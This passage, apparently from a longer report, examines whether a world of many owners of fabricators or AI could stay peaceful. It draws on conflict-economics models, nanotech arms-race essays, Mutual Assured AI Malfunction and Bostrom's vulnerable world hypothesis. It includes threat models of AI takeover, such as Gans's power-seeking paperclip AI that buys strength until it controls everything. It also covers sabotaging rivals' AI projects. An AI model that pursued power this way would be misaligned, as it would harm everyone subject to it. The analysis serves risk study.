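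Fabricators would weaken that protection. A captured machine can make weapons for its new owner as readily as for the old one, so the resource people fight over would again be a means of fighting. The protection would remain if the machine depended on a skilled operator or on supplies that the captor could not get.

*The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) models contestants as groups whose members would each rather let someone else do the fighting. This reluctance holds down the total effort put into fighting, so a mixture of fighting and production remains stable even with m above 1, though it becomes easier to disrupt as m rises. An individual with a thousand automated weapons has no reluctant followers, so the reluctance that would limit fighting by an army would not limit fighting by the machines.

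Kevin Dowd, also covered in Powell and Stringham's survey, objects that Hirshleifer overlooked peaceful anarchy. People who expect to deal with each other again can develop customary law and take their disputes to private judges. Medieval Iceland had courts for about three hundred years with no government to enforce their judgments. The winner of a case enforced the judgment personally or sold the claim to somebody stronger. This is good evidence that order does not always need a ruler. But the system depended on people knowing who had done the harm, and on no offender being able to destroy the whole community first.

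The choice of formula matters as well. Hirshleifer's ratio gives a side with 1,100 weapons against 1,000 the same odds as a side with 11 against 10. Economists also use a version in which the odds depend on the difference between the arsenals:

p1 = 1/(1 + e^(k(G2 − G1)))

G1 and G2 are the numbers of weapons, p1 is side 1's chance of winning, and k sets how much each extra weapon counts. With k at 0.1, 11 weapons against 10 give a 52 percent chance of winning, and 1,100 against 1,000 make victory almost certain. Two arsenals growing at the same rate could therefore become less stable, because the gap between them also grows. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* analyses this version and finds four possible outcomes: peace, submission, insurgency and war. Better weapons often push the sides towards conflict and less often help to end it. Nobody knows which formula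 would fit fabricator-made weapons, so Hirshleifer's threshold of 1 is useful as a warning about feedback but unreliable for forecasting.

### Hobbes and the power to kill anyone

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes started from the claim that people are equal in the sense that the weakest is strong enough to kill the strongest, by a secret plan or with the help of others. He thought that this equality makes people distrust one another, and that the reasonable response to distrust is to strike first. He argued that even people who would be content with what they have must try to gain power over others, because some of their neighbours enjoy conquest and people who only defend themselves will not survive for long.

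Hobbes's argument depends mainly on fear. The people in it are rational enough to see that striking first may save them, and to accept a ruler who could end the danger. Growth plays little part, since Hobbes thought that nobody would build or farm much while anyone could take the results. He also counted as war any period in which people are plainly ready to fight, even if nobody is fighting, so by his definition Hirshleifer's stable anarchy is a permanent war.

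Hobbes thought that rulers were in a different position from private people. Kings also keep their weapons pointed at each other, but their forts and armies protect their subjects' work. A million private owners of fabricators would have no fortified frontiers between them to protect anyone's work in this way.

Philosophers have reworked the argument in different ways. According to Powell and Stringham, Jean Hampton thought that cooperation was in everyone's long-term interest, but that a few short-sighted people would drive the others to pre-emptive violence. Gregory Kavka held that the case against anarchy needs evidence as well as logic, because a state is an improvement only if it does not threaten people's security more than anarchy does.

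The best-known reason for optimism is that people who deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited specialists to submit computer programs for a tournament in which pairs of players chose 200 times whether to cooperate or cheat. The winner, tit for tat, was the simplest entry. It cooperated at first and then copied the other player's previous move. A cheated player lost one round and could retaliate in the next. When cheating means killing the other player, the victim can't retaliate, so someone else has to punish the killer.

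### Kaplan's unit veto system

The political scientist Morton Kaplan described a "unit veto" system in *System and Process in International Politics* (1957). Every actor in this system can destroy any other but cannot prevent its own destruction in return. Kaplan thought that such a standoff could last only if every actor was ready to resist threats and to retaliate when attacked.

Hobbes and Kaplan both begin with people who have an equal power to kill. Fear is a reason to attack in Hobbes's case, because the victim dies without retaliating, but a reason to wait in Kaplan's, where the victim can still hit back. Weapons that survive a first attack can therefore turn Hobbes's situation into Kaplan's. Kaplan's standoff also requires people to value their own survival, know who attacked them, and convince everyone that they would carry out a threat that could no longer save them. Each member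 of a group of ten has to deter nine others, which makes 90 threats in total, and a million people would have to make almost a trillion.

Someone who can already destroy everybody gains nothing from a larger arsenal, so an arms race in such weapons has little point. But someone with a working shield could attack without fear of retaliation.

Jackson and Nei (2015), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, offer a formal model that comes close to Kaplan's case. They call a set of alliances "war-stable" if it meets three conditions:

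- no country is open to a successful attack;
- no two countries could make a successful attack possible by forming a new alliance;
- every existing alliance protects its members, in that a country dropping one would become vulnerable.

Without trade, no set of alliances is stable when some countries can still defeat others. Countries drop allies they don't need, and others then join forces to exploit the gaps this leaves. But if every country had nuclear weapons, Jackson and Nei suggest the world could be stable with no alliances at all, because nobody would need any.

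Their other route to stability is trade, which gives countries a reason to keep allies they do not need for defence and makes attacking a trading partner expensive. Wars per pair of countries fell from 0.00056 a year in 1820–1959 to 0.00005 in 1960–2000, while trade grew enormously. Nuclear weapons spread in the same decades, so we cannot tell from these figures alone how much of the fall was due to trade. If trade was important, fabricators with high closure could remove one reason for peace, because an owner who can make nearly everything has less to lose by attacking a supplier.

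The alliances might also last longer if people looked further ahead. Garfinkel and Skaperdas discuss a test called farsighted stability, which assumes that people consider the whole chain of reactions to a move, whereas Nash's test holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. A member who would gain at first by leaving an alliance may stay because its departure would lead others to leave too, until everyone was fighting alone. Niou and Ordeshook (1990) are more cautious about what such theory can establish. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, they prove that competition among self-interested states can keep all of them sovereign in at least one world, which they acknowledge is abstract.

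### The jungle

A world can also be free of fighting because the weak have given up resisting the strong. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models a world where everyone has a known rank in strength, and a stronger person can take anything from a weaker one without loss. An equilibrium is a division of goods in which nobody wants anything more that they are strong enough to take.

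Suppose three people of different strength compete for three houses, each with room for one person. The strongest takes the house she likes best, the second strongest takes his favourite of the other two, and the weakest gets what is left. Nobody then moves, because any house a person would prefer belongs to someone stronger. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that such an equilibrium always exists in their model. Under standard assumptions it is also unique and efficient (no other division would help one person without hurting another), though it may still be very unfair.

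This order needs very little fear, since everyone knows who would win a fight and so nobody starts one. It does need people to judge their own rank correctly and to have limited wants. If the strongest person's wants had no limit, that person would take everything. The model also excludes coalitions, so two weaker people cannot combine against a stronger one, although Hobbes expected them to.

The ranking never changes, and weapons that build better weapons would upset it. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, adds a newcomer who can buy strength. The newcomer is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, a common example of a harmless-sounding goal with no natural limit. It goes on buying strength for as long as the next step brings in more than it costs, or

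f(s) > c′(s)

where f(s) is what people of strength s own and c′(s) is the cost of a little more strength at that level. Suppose strength runs from 0 to 1, people at every level own the same amount, 1, and reaching strength s costs s². The AI stops at 0.5, halfway up. If the cost of strength falls by half, it gains by going all the way to the top and taking everything. A moderate improvement in the tools is enough to turn a limited theft into total control. The AI also has to pay for each step out of what it has already taken, so it can get stuck early if the first steps are expensive.

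Gans then argues that the AI might choose not to seek power. If it can gain power only by switching on a second AI designed for that purpose, the second AI could take the first one's resources, so the first is better off leaving it switched off. Someone with self-improving weapons might hold back for the same reason if the weapons could develop aims of their own, but the owner of an obedient fabricator would not have that reason.

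### Three routes to stability

Peace could last among many armed people if none of them wants to attack. They might already have enough, as in the jungle, or profit too much from trade, or fear retaliation, as in Kaplan's standoff. Such a peace depends on the motives and judgement of every armed person, including those who are angry, mistaken or suicidal.

An equilibrium could also last because no attack can succeed. Hirshleifer's balance survives when extra fighting effort gains a side little. Good defences also help. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version of the battle formula in which one side, usually the defender, has the better chance of winning even when both have the same number of weapons. Malice matters less in this case, because even an attacker with the worst intentions fails. But the defences have to keep up as the weapons change.

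An equilibrium could also be stable because nobody is allowed to attack. Hobbes's answer was a ruler strong enough to frighten everyone else. The alternative is an agreement among equals to give up their weapons, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that weapons are the usual means of enforcing an agreement, so people would be giving up the means of enforcing this one. Whoever does the enforcing must also notice an attack in time to stop it.

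These routes can work together. If an authority stops nine in ten attempts and defences defeat nine in ten of the rest, one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Anyone arguing for instability therefore has to show that all three routes combined would be insufficient.

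## Fast-growing arsenals and the motive to strike first

Deterrence is most likely to work among a few states with a lot to lose, but Gubrud argued that self-replicating production would make it fail even among them. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he assumed that several powers would reach molecular manufacturing at about the same time, because he doubted that any country would get far enough ahead to disarm the rest. He thought the danger would come from nearly equal powers watching each other.

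### Gubrud and Treder on the end of the nuclear balance

Gubrud's first point was about arms races. The machines might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, and a country with the right facilities could turn a small stock of them into a finished arsenal in about a day. Production would stop only when materials or energy ran short. A rival that started one generation late would have half as many weapons, and one that started two generations late would have a quarter. Gubrud thought a surprise attack might succeed with an advantage of a few to one, so a government that saw the other side begin building could not safely wait to find out how far it meant to go.

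According to Gubrud, human labor limited how fast arsenals could grow during the Cold War, because workers got tired, made mistakes and went home, however much they feared the enemy. AI that could run mines, factories and design offices would remove that limit even if molecular manufacturing were never developed. A production system that needs no people can in principle build more of itself, though he expected ordinary factories to do so much more slowly than molecular manufacturing would.

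His second point was about crises. In the Cold War each superpower could hide missile submarines in the ocean, which reassured both that they could retaliate. Gubrud expected cheap sensors to fill the sea and make anything that large easy to find. Small weapons from both sides would then mingle throughout the oceans and in orbit. With a thousand times as many weapons in the same volume of water, neighbouring weapons would be about ten times closer, so one moving at the same speed would arrive in a tenth of the time. An attacker could strike everywhere at once, while the victim would need time to relay a warning and its machines would need time to react.

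Fast-growing arsenals and the motive to strike first reinforce each other. A country with poorer technology might start building early and in secret, then attack once its rivals noticed, before it lost its lead. A country with a large arsenal might attack a competitor that was catching up.

Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, credited the long peace between major powers to the fear of mutual destruction and countries' dependence on each other's trade, and expected molecular manufacturing to weaken both. Nuclear programmes need large research and industrial efforts, which other countries can track. A country with nanofactories could test designs cheaply and then produce a vast number of weapons overnight, so other countries would not know what weapons it might have a week later. More countries would have such weapons than have nuclear ones. Countries that made everything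 at home would also have less reason to stay on good terms with each other.

Treder conceded that not knowing an enemy's strength might make governments more cautious, but he thought it could equally tempt them to strike before the weapons spread. He also expected armed groups to form inside countries, coups and civil wars to recur, and some states to break up into what he called tribes. In that case a balance among governments would not be enough, because the governments might not last.

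Neither argument is based on a working machine. In *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast episode, the security scholar Herb Lin observes that people can leave out the difficulties when they describe a technology nobody has yet. Gubrud had made a similar complaint about Pentagon planners, who imagined weapons that always worked and enemies that never adapted. Much depends on his own fifteen-minute machines, which deserve the same suspicion.

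### What a lead is worth

If two sides begin with the same small stock and double it at the same rate, a head start of L days gives the leader an arsenal larger by a factor of

2^(L/T)

where T is the doubling time in days. The table applies this to a lead of one week. Its last two columns use the ratio version of the battle formula, with decisiveness m, to turn the lead into a chance of winning.

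| Doubling time | Leader's arsenal as a multiple of the rival's | Leader's chance if m = 1 | Leader's chance if m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 128 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| One week | 2 | 67% | 89% |
| One month | 1.18 | 54% | 62% |
| One year | 1.01 | 50% | 51% |

A week's lead is overwhelming if capacity doubles every day, but it gives an advantage of only about 1 percent if capacity doubles every year. Binder estimated that a fully automated economy would double about once a year. At that rate, a government could spend a month confirming a report of its rival's build-up and fall only about 6 percent behind. The panic Gubrud describes would therefore require tools that double far faster than any of the estimates for robots and factories, at something like Drexler's unconfirmed figure of under three hours per doubling.

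Even an overwhelming lead is temporary if both sides eventually run out of materials. Suppose each side starts with one weapon, doubles its arsenal daily, and has enough materials for about a million. The leader reaches that limit on day 20, when a rival that started a week later has about 8,000. The ratio between them then halves every day until they are equal on day 27. Both sides know that a leader that distrusts its rival has less than four weeks to attack while it is still ahead.

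A lasting difference in speed upsets the balance more than a head start does. If two sides start together with equal numbers of machines, but one side's double every 0.9 days and the other's every day, the faster side has nearly five times as many after twenty days. Gubrud thought exactly matched technologies were unrealistic, so the balance would keep shifting until scarcity stopped it.

### Yudkowsky on tools that absorb their supply chains

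In his 2008 essay *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky started from the same arithmetic. He imagined a hundred groups trying to build self-replicating nanotechnology, one of which succeeds a week before the others. It seems at first that this group could take over the world.

He then gave two reasons to doubt it. A group with a huge number of copying machines still needs weapons, or some other way to govern, and somebody has to design them. Unless finished and tested weapon designs are already public, a week may be far too short. Yudkowsky thought that design would stay difficult after manufacturing had become easy. He pointed to software, where programmers control every bit but still need enormous effort to make a program do what they want. He found Drexler's *Nanosystems* cautious about almost everything except debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken component would fail visibly, immediately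 and without side effects.

His other reason was that closure, the share of itself that a system can make, rises by degrees, so a system that makes 99 percent of itself may still need one expensive chip from outside. If twenty-five countries are racing and sharing some of their results, one of them won't suddenly gain self-replication while the rest have nothing. By the time the first country's machines can copy themselves from raw materials in their surroundings, other countries will already have machines that copy themselves from prepared feedstock, and still others will be able to build theirs on assembly lines.

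This gradual path weakens Gubrud's case considerably, since it shrinks the jumps in power that would make a surprise attack attractive. Yudkowsky said he was willing to believe in it, but warned that it depends on many things, any of which could go wrong, and that people might become afraid before the machines existed. He could not say, for example, what would happen to nuclear deterrence if American intelligence reported that Russia would have self-replicating nanotechnology in a year.

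Yudkowsky's main claim in the essay is about what happens after everybody has the technology. He compared this with computing, where a laboratory may make a battery or chip 50 percent better, but someone usually still has to build a factory, find suppliers and bring down the cost, which gives rivals years to respond. A country whose tools needed no outside supply chain could rebuild its weapons around the improvement almost immediately. Its rivals' defence ministers might have five minutes to work out how the balance of power had changed, and this might happen as often as technical breakthroughs are announced now.

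The effect is stronger if the tools also do the research. Yudkowsky imagined states using uploads, which are computer emulations of human brains, running ten thousand times as fast as people. Fifty minutes is then nearly a year of working time for them. If one state makes its uploads think 50 percent faster and keeps the method secret for fifty minutes, it gains about half a year of extra research, perhaps enough to find the next improvement. He did not expect this to happen and used it only to illustrate the principle that races become less stable as tools take over more of their supply chains.

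"I'm not claiming it's impossible for that world to be stable," Yudkowsky wrote, but he concluded that it would be less stable than ours and would need additional forces to hold it together. He noted that the Victorians might have thought stability impossible in a world with nuclear missiles that arrive in ten minutes. His claim is weaker than Gubrud's, that deterrence would become obsolete, and easier to defend.

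### Hanson on trade and total war

The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating Yudkowsky at the time, doubted that tools would absorb their supply chains at all. In *Dreams of Autarky*, a 1999 essay he republished during the debate, Hanson argued that people who imagine the future expect far too much self-sufficiency. They picture space colonies, factories and research groups that, like small tribes in the past, need nobody else. Isolated groups do become more capable over time, but groups that trade stay well ahead of them. A highly automated factory might still buy most of its inputs from other highly automated factories.

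Yudkowsky answered with the example of computers. The typical computer did nearly all its work on its own general-purpose processor, even though sending data costs almost nothing and special-purpose chips are much faster at many tasks. He admitted that this proved nothing. Computing has since become more like what Hanson described, because the hardest work, such as training AI models, now happens in distant data centres with specialised chips that depend on suppliers in many countries.

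But Hanson's argument is mainly about what is most profitable in peacetime. A state that fears a blockade may accept slower and more expensive production to avoid depending on imports, as countries already do when they subsidise their own farms and weapons makers. Trade restrains such a state only while it expects to be better off trading than fighting.

Hanson's second argument was that expecting a war can cause one. *Total Tech Wars* defined a total war as a conflict in which each side believes the other will accept nothing less than complete victory, and concludes that it must not cooperate or share anything. He argued that such a war exists whenever a substantial group believes it does. People can describe any important technology as the subject of a total war, and if enough powerful people do, others have to act as if it were true. He urged writers not to create this danger by talking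 about it carelessly, and pointed to the many wasteful projects governments had started because they thought their region must win some technological race.

This applies to the two neighbours with fabricators, whose fear of attack could start a war neither wanted. Hanson added that a new technology makes outcomes more variable, which gives hope to whoever is behind and frightens whoever is ahead. Both may then want to act early.

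Yudkowsky replied that belief is only part of it, and distinguished three kinds of technological landscape. In the smoothest, nobody can take over even if nobody shares discoveries. In the middle one, a group that keeps its discoveries to itself can dominate, but if everyone shares, the leader controls only a small part of total progress. In the steepest, one group may at some point be able to take over even after years of sharing. Self-fulfilling prophecies matter only in the middle case. He placed nanotechnology in the middle case and AI in the steepest.

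The two men disagree less about fabricators than their exchange suggests. If nanotechnology belongs in the middle case, whether one group dominates depends on whether the participants share, which depends on what they expect of each other. Hanson's advice would then be valuable. For AI, he demanded a much better argument than that the stakes are high, since many technologies have had high stakes without producing total war.

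### When a declining side attacks

Fear of falling behind can also start a war between governments that understand their situation perfectly. The political scientist Robert Powell showed how in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). In his model, two states divide a stream of benefits, such as the income from a territory. War destroys part of it, so some peaceful division always leaves both better off than fighting. But neither state can bind itself to respect that division later.

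Suppose that the benefits are worth 1 in each period and that war destroys a share d of them permanently, with the winner taking the rest. A benefit next period is worth δ times as much as one today, so δ, the discount factor, measures patience. The declining side's chance of winning is w0 if it fights now and w1 from the next period on. Fighting now is worth

w0(1 − d)/(1 − δ)

To prevent an attack, the rising side can hand over everything today, which is worth 1. It can promise more for later, but it will be stronger by then and can cut the payments down to what the other side could get by fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most

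1 + δw1(1 − d)/(1 − δ)

The declining side does better by fighting now when

(1 − d)(w0 − δw1) > 1 − δ

If w0 = 0.70, d = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the declining side fights when its chance of winning is about to fall below roughly 0.65. A drop of five percentage points is enough to make it fight, even though war will destroy a tenth of everything and that side has a 30 percent chance of losing completely.

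That result assumes that the rising side sets the terms, as does Powell's later model in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. In the 2006 version, the declining side makes the offers, so it keeps whatever the two save by avoiding war. These better terms for the declining side make peace more durable. The right-hand side of the condition becomes 1 − δ(1 − d), and the declining side fights only if its chance will fall below about 0.54.

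This applies to self-copying tools because they can shift power quickly. The rising side can offer a year's benefits as compensation if power shifts over a year, but only a day's benefits if it shifts overnight. A discount factor of 0.9 a year is about 0.9997 a day. With the other numbers unchanged, almost any lasting fall in power then gives the declining side a reason to fight if the rising side will set the terms. If the declining side will set them, a fall of about 11 points is enough, compared with 16 when the shift takes a year.

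A first-strike incentive produces the same problem without any growth. In Powell's version of this, adapted from the political scientist James Fearon, a side's chance of winning is higher by f if it attacks and lower by f if the other side does. No division satisfies both sides when

2f(1 − d) > d

If war destroys a tenth of the benefits, an f of about 5.6 points is enough to rule out any agreement that two equal states would both keep. Each would then win about 56 percent of the wars it started and 44 percent of those its rival started. The advantage of surprise between Gubrud's mingled fleets might easily exceed 5.6 points, since he expected it to grow with the fleets.

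The cost of staying armed can also make war attractive. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In the simplest case, at least one side prefers war once the two together spend a larger share of their resources on arms than war would destroy. An arms race that ends only when materials run out would probably pass that point. Cheap fabricators lower the cost of each weapon, but this does not help if both sides respond by making a million times as many.

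Powell saw reason to doubt that shifts in power are as large as his condition requires. States can respond to a rival's growth by spending more on arms, which should offset part of the shift. With fast tools, the declining side could respond quickly too, provided it notices in time and has the materials. But Krainin (2015) extends this account of preventive war to long-term shifts in power and finds that slow shifts can also lead to war after some delay.

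The result depends heavily on whether anyone notices the shift. In Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns*, a state decides whether to arm, and its rival may or may not find out. If the rival can see everything, peace holds, because the first state knows that arming would bring an attack and so does not arm. If the first state can arm in secret, it may be tempted to, and its rival may attack without conclusive evidence. The more effective such attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro use the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their example.

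If nobody can track production, as Treder worries, an idle nanofactory would look the same from outside as one about to make weapons. Owning a nanofactory would then be enough to invite an attack, whatever the owner intended.

### Nuclear arsenals as a brake

Nuclear weapons have so far meant that a major war would be enormously destructive, and states could keep them when fabricators arrived. Yudkowsky expected old missiles to deter attacks with crude nanotechnology. Gubrud agreed that they would remain a powerful deterrent until nanosystems had become very refined, and doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal even then.

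Powell's condition gives some support to this. In the 2006 version, if war would destroy half of everything, a declining side with a 70 percent chance of winning never fights, however far or fast it is about to fall. The support is weaker in the version where the rising side sets the terms, because those terms may leave its rival with little more than a ruinous war would, so the rival has less to lose by fighting.

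Deterrence also depends on retaliatory weapons getting through. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads, a surprise attack destroys 90 percent of them, and defences stop 95 percent of the rest. Five still arrive, which is enough to deter almost anyone. If the attack destroys 99 percent and the defences stop 99 percent of the rest, the expected number is 0.1, and the attacker has about a nine in ten chance of suffering no retaliation. Gubrud thought that fabricators could raise both percentages. They could produce almost any number of interceptors, and could build deep shelters for a whole population within days. Tiny machines might enter a rival's bases and disable its weapons, so the rival could not tell spying from the first stage of an attack.

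A country that expected this could build more warheads, and fabricators could help with that too. Gubrud imagined arsenals of hundreds of thousands or even millions. In the example above, 100,000 warheads would raise the number of arrivals from 0.1 back to ten. That might keep the peace for a while, but it would make any failure much worse.

The historical evidence on this kind of transition is mixed. Gubrud pointed to the thirteen years between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis, when new weapons kept upsetting the balance and American plans relied on a massive first strike if war seemed inevitable. The two countries came close to nuclear war in 1962. But even a strong motive for preventive war does not necessarily lead a government to start one. The United States held a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and did not use it to stop the Soviet programme, although it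 could see that its advantage would not last.

### Whether the first unscrupulous user would win

Deterrence requires at least two armed sides, and a sufficiently powerful tool might leave only one. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed this by phone and email. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, worried about AI that would rewrite itself and act on its own. Karnofsky thought people would more likely build something like a route planner, which would take a user's goal, work out a plan and explain the likely results without carrying anything out.

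Karnofsky thought this could be dangerous because a greedy user could ask how to develop superweapons. Tallinn asked whether groups with competing programs would feel pressure to make theirs the strongest, keep it running constantly and sabotage the others. Karnofsky agreed, especially about sabotage, but thought a contest among several ruthless groups was very unlikely to last long enough to matter. "The first reckless and unethical person to turn theirs on probably wins," he wrote. He thought a one-day lead could be decisive, and in a later email he supposed the owner would have at least a week.

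If he was right, a stable balance would have little chance to form, because the first owner willing to use such a program in this way would end the competition. Whether peace survived would then depend on who that owner was. Karnofsky thought the program would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people impose checks.

Tallinn was less sure that such a team would win. A program that was brilliant in some fields and weak in others would leave its owner open to attack in the weak ones, and a world full of intelligent opponents is hard to predict. Turning a plan into a working weapon also takes time. Even an instantly designed weapon would need testing, and a week is a short time to build anything large. Karnofsky's forecast is most plausible for attacks that need little construction, such as attacks on computer networks, or for an owner who already has fast fabricators.

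Shulman and Armstrong, in a 2011 abstract on AI arms races, discussed the same worry at greater length, for states. They thought no single generation of technology was likely to let its owner disarm a nuclear rival, but AI that greatly accelerated research could turn a lead of a few months into one of many generations. If research ran fifty times faster, a three-month lead would equal twelve and a half years of research at the old pace. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so competitors have been several years apart before, even though Soviet spies and British scientists had been inside the American project.

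This argument depends on how widely the acceleration spreads. If rivals can copy the research or buy the same tools, they speed up too and the gap stays small. The acceleration may also be modest. At the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, a three-month lead would amount to only six months of progress at the old pace.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If someone could gain a decisive lead, their rivals have a reason to stop them before they do. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, built a strategy on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to gain sole control of a vastly superior AI could expect other states to sabotage the project, first by spying and covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, by attacks on its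 data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this threat would deter every state from trying. It suggests that the major powers are already close to this position, and recommends that they make it safer by agreeing on clear steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what they are doing.

The threat of sabotage only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it does not need to know what its rival is planning. A saboteur has to act before the dangerous system is finished, which makes the threat a form of preventive war. The threat can keep the peace in the way Debs and Monteiro describe if everybody can see who is getting ahead.

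Critics doubt that they can. Wildeford argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work, in part because states would struggle to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance or to see how close a rival was to achieving it. Satellites can find a large data centre but not a better training method, which may exist only as a few pages of code. Sabotage might also only delay the target, which would then hide or bury its computers. A government that bombs a nuclear power's data centres cannot be confident that the other side will treat the attack as limited. Vague red lines alone do not rule out the proposal, since nuclear deterrence has lasted for decades despite them, but in a fast race, either overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be decisive.

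False alarms become much more frequent with thousands of actors. Suppose that an innocent project has a 1 percent chance each year of looking like a bid for domination. Five powers with one project each would produce about one false alarm every twenty years, while a thousand projects would produce about ten a year. Each false alarm might lead to an attack on an innocent party, and everyone else would learn to hide their work or strike first.

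It is also unclear who would do the sabotage. Stopping a dangerous project protects everybody, but only the saboteur spends the resources and risks revenge. Among five powers, each has good reason to act because it cannot count on the others, but among thousands, most would leave the job to someone else. A few strong states might take it on, but small owners could not threaten them in return, so the strong states would be policing everyone else.

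The targets would also differ. A project to train the most powerful AI needs a large, expensive site that a saboteur could attack and its owner would not want to lose. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model may have no such site. Destroying that person's computer would leave every other copy of the model running, and threatening to destroy it would not deter anyone who could get another copy within hours.

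## When destructive power is in very many hands

Peace could also fail without any race or rivalry. Even if almost everyone would happily leave everyone else alone, a large enough group of people who can each cause a catastrophe will probably include somebody who wants to, or who does it by mistake. This argument for instability relies only on how many people have that power, so it applies to private owners more directly than theories about states do.

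### Easy nukes

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom credits more to luck than to careful policy.

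Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world with different physics, where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard discovers an easy way to build a nuclear bomb. He would want to keep it secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if he convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, students shut out of their field would wonder why, and some would work it out. Foreign scientists would discover it themselves. The government might then try to confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expects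 that nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would destroy many cities, and that governments would enforce the ban with informants, police raids and executions on the spot. He calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody has the means to build another bomb.

Scott Alexander had told a similar story in *Should AI Be Open?*, a 2015 blog post about the founding of OpenAI. Well-meaning people worry that one country will monopolise the bomb, so they send every household instructions for building one from car parts. Any mistake destroys a hemisphere, and both hemispheres are gone within a week. The post also quotes Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, who argued that most people are good and that together, with many AIs on their side, they could contain the occasional villain. That may be right when a villain needs months to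 do serious harm, but not when a single explosion does the damage before anyone can respond.

Bostrom's general claim is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
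- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in global GDP lasting more than a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people, so even an attack that killed ten million would fall far short.

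Even if the hypothesis is true, the world could leave the default condition in time to save civilisation. Bostrom's remedies are stronger global governance and much more surveillance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

He treats arms races as a separate kind of vulnerability. A handful of leaders able to launch a nuclear first strike would be little cause for alarm if only one leader in a million would do it. An arms race is dangerous because it gives ordinary leaders a reason to strike. Easy nukes, by contrast, would be dangerous even if ordinary people had every reason not to use them.

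### The arithmetic

Let N be the number of people who hold the power, r the chance that any one of them tries to misuse it in a given year, and q the share of attempts that defences stop. Each holder then causes a disaster with probability r(1 − q) a year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − r(1 − q))^N. For small r this is very close to exp(−Nr(1 − q)), so

yearly chance of disaster ≈ 1 − exp(−N × r × (1 − q))

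The table assumes that each holder has a one in a million chance of attempting misuse each year. The last column gives how long it takes for the cumulative chance of a disaster to reach 50%.

| Holders | Attempts stopped | Yearly chance of disaster | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 0.1% | about 690 years |
| 1 million | none | 63% | about 8 months |
| 1 million | 99% | 1% | about 69 years |
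| 1 million | 99.9% | 0.1% | about 690 years |
| 1 billion | 99.9% | 63% | about 8 months |

Good defences greatly reduce the yearly chance of disaster if the number of holders stays the same. But if there are a million holders and their number doubles every year, while defences still stop 99.9 percent of attempts, that chance climbs from 0.1 percent back to about 64 percent after ten years. By the end of that year, the chance that at least one disaster has happened is about 87 percent. Stopping 99.99 percent of attempts would delay this rise in risk by only three years and four months.

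The physician John Sotos used almost the same model to estimate how long technological civilisations last, which astronomers need to know to work out how many they might hear from. Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, supposes that E people are able to end civilisation and that each does so with probability P a year. The median survival time is then about

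0.7/(E × P) years

Sotos's P already allows for defences, so it corresponds to r(1 − q). He used a database of biomedical papers to estimate how many people might come to have this power through biotechnology. Even with optimistic assumptions about how people behave, he calculated a median survival time of decades to centuries. After 80 times the median, only about one civilisation in 10^24 would survive, which he thought could explain why astronomers have not heard from any. That silence has many other possible explanations, so it is very weak evidence for the model.

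Even a small number of holders can make catastrophe likely if each is careless. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) imagines 500 people who each have a 1 percent chance per decade of accidentally pressing a doomsday button. The chance that at least one presses it within a decade is 99 percent. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2017) makes the same point about malice in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, arguing that although violence may be declining on average, the danger depends on the most extreme person with the most extreme technology.

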